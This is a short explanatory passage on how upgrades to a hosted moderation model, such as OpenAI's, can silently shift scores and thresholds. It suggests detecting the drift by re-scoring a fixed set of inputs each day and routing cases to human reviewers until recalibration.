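A company that uses a model through an online service may not know when the model changes. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, scores text and images for categories such as harassment and violence. OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and warns that customers' own rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A website that sends every post with a violence score above 0.7 to a reviewer could therefore miss more of the violent posts after an upgrade, without having changed anything itself.

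An operator can look for such changes without labels by sending the same few hundred inputs to the service every day and comparing the scores. Since the inputs are identical, a shift larger than the usual variation must come from the service. The operator can then send all cases to people until a new calibration set is ready.
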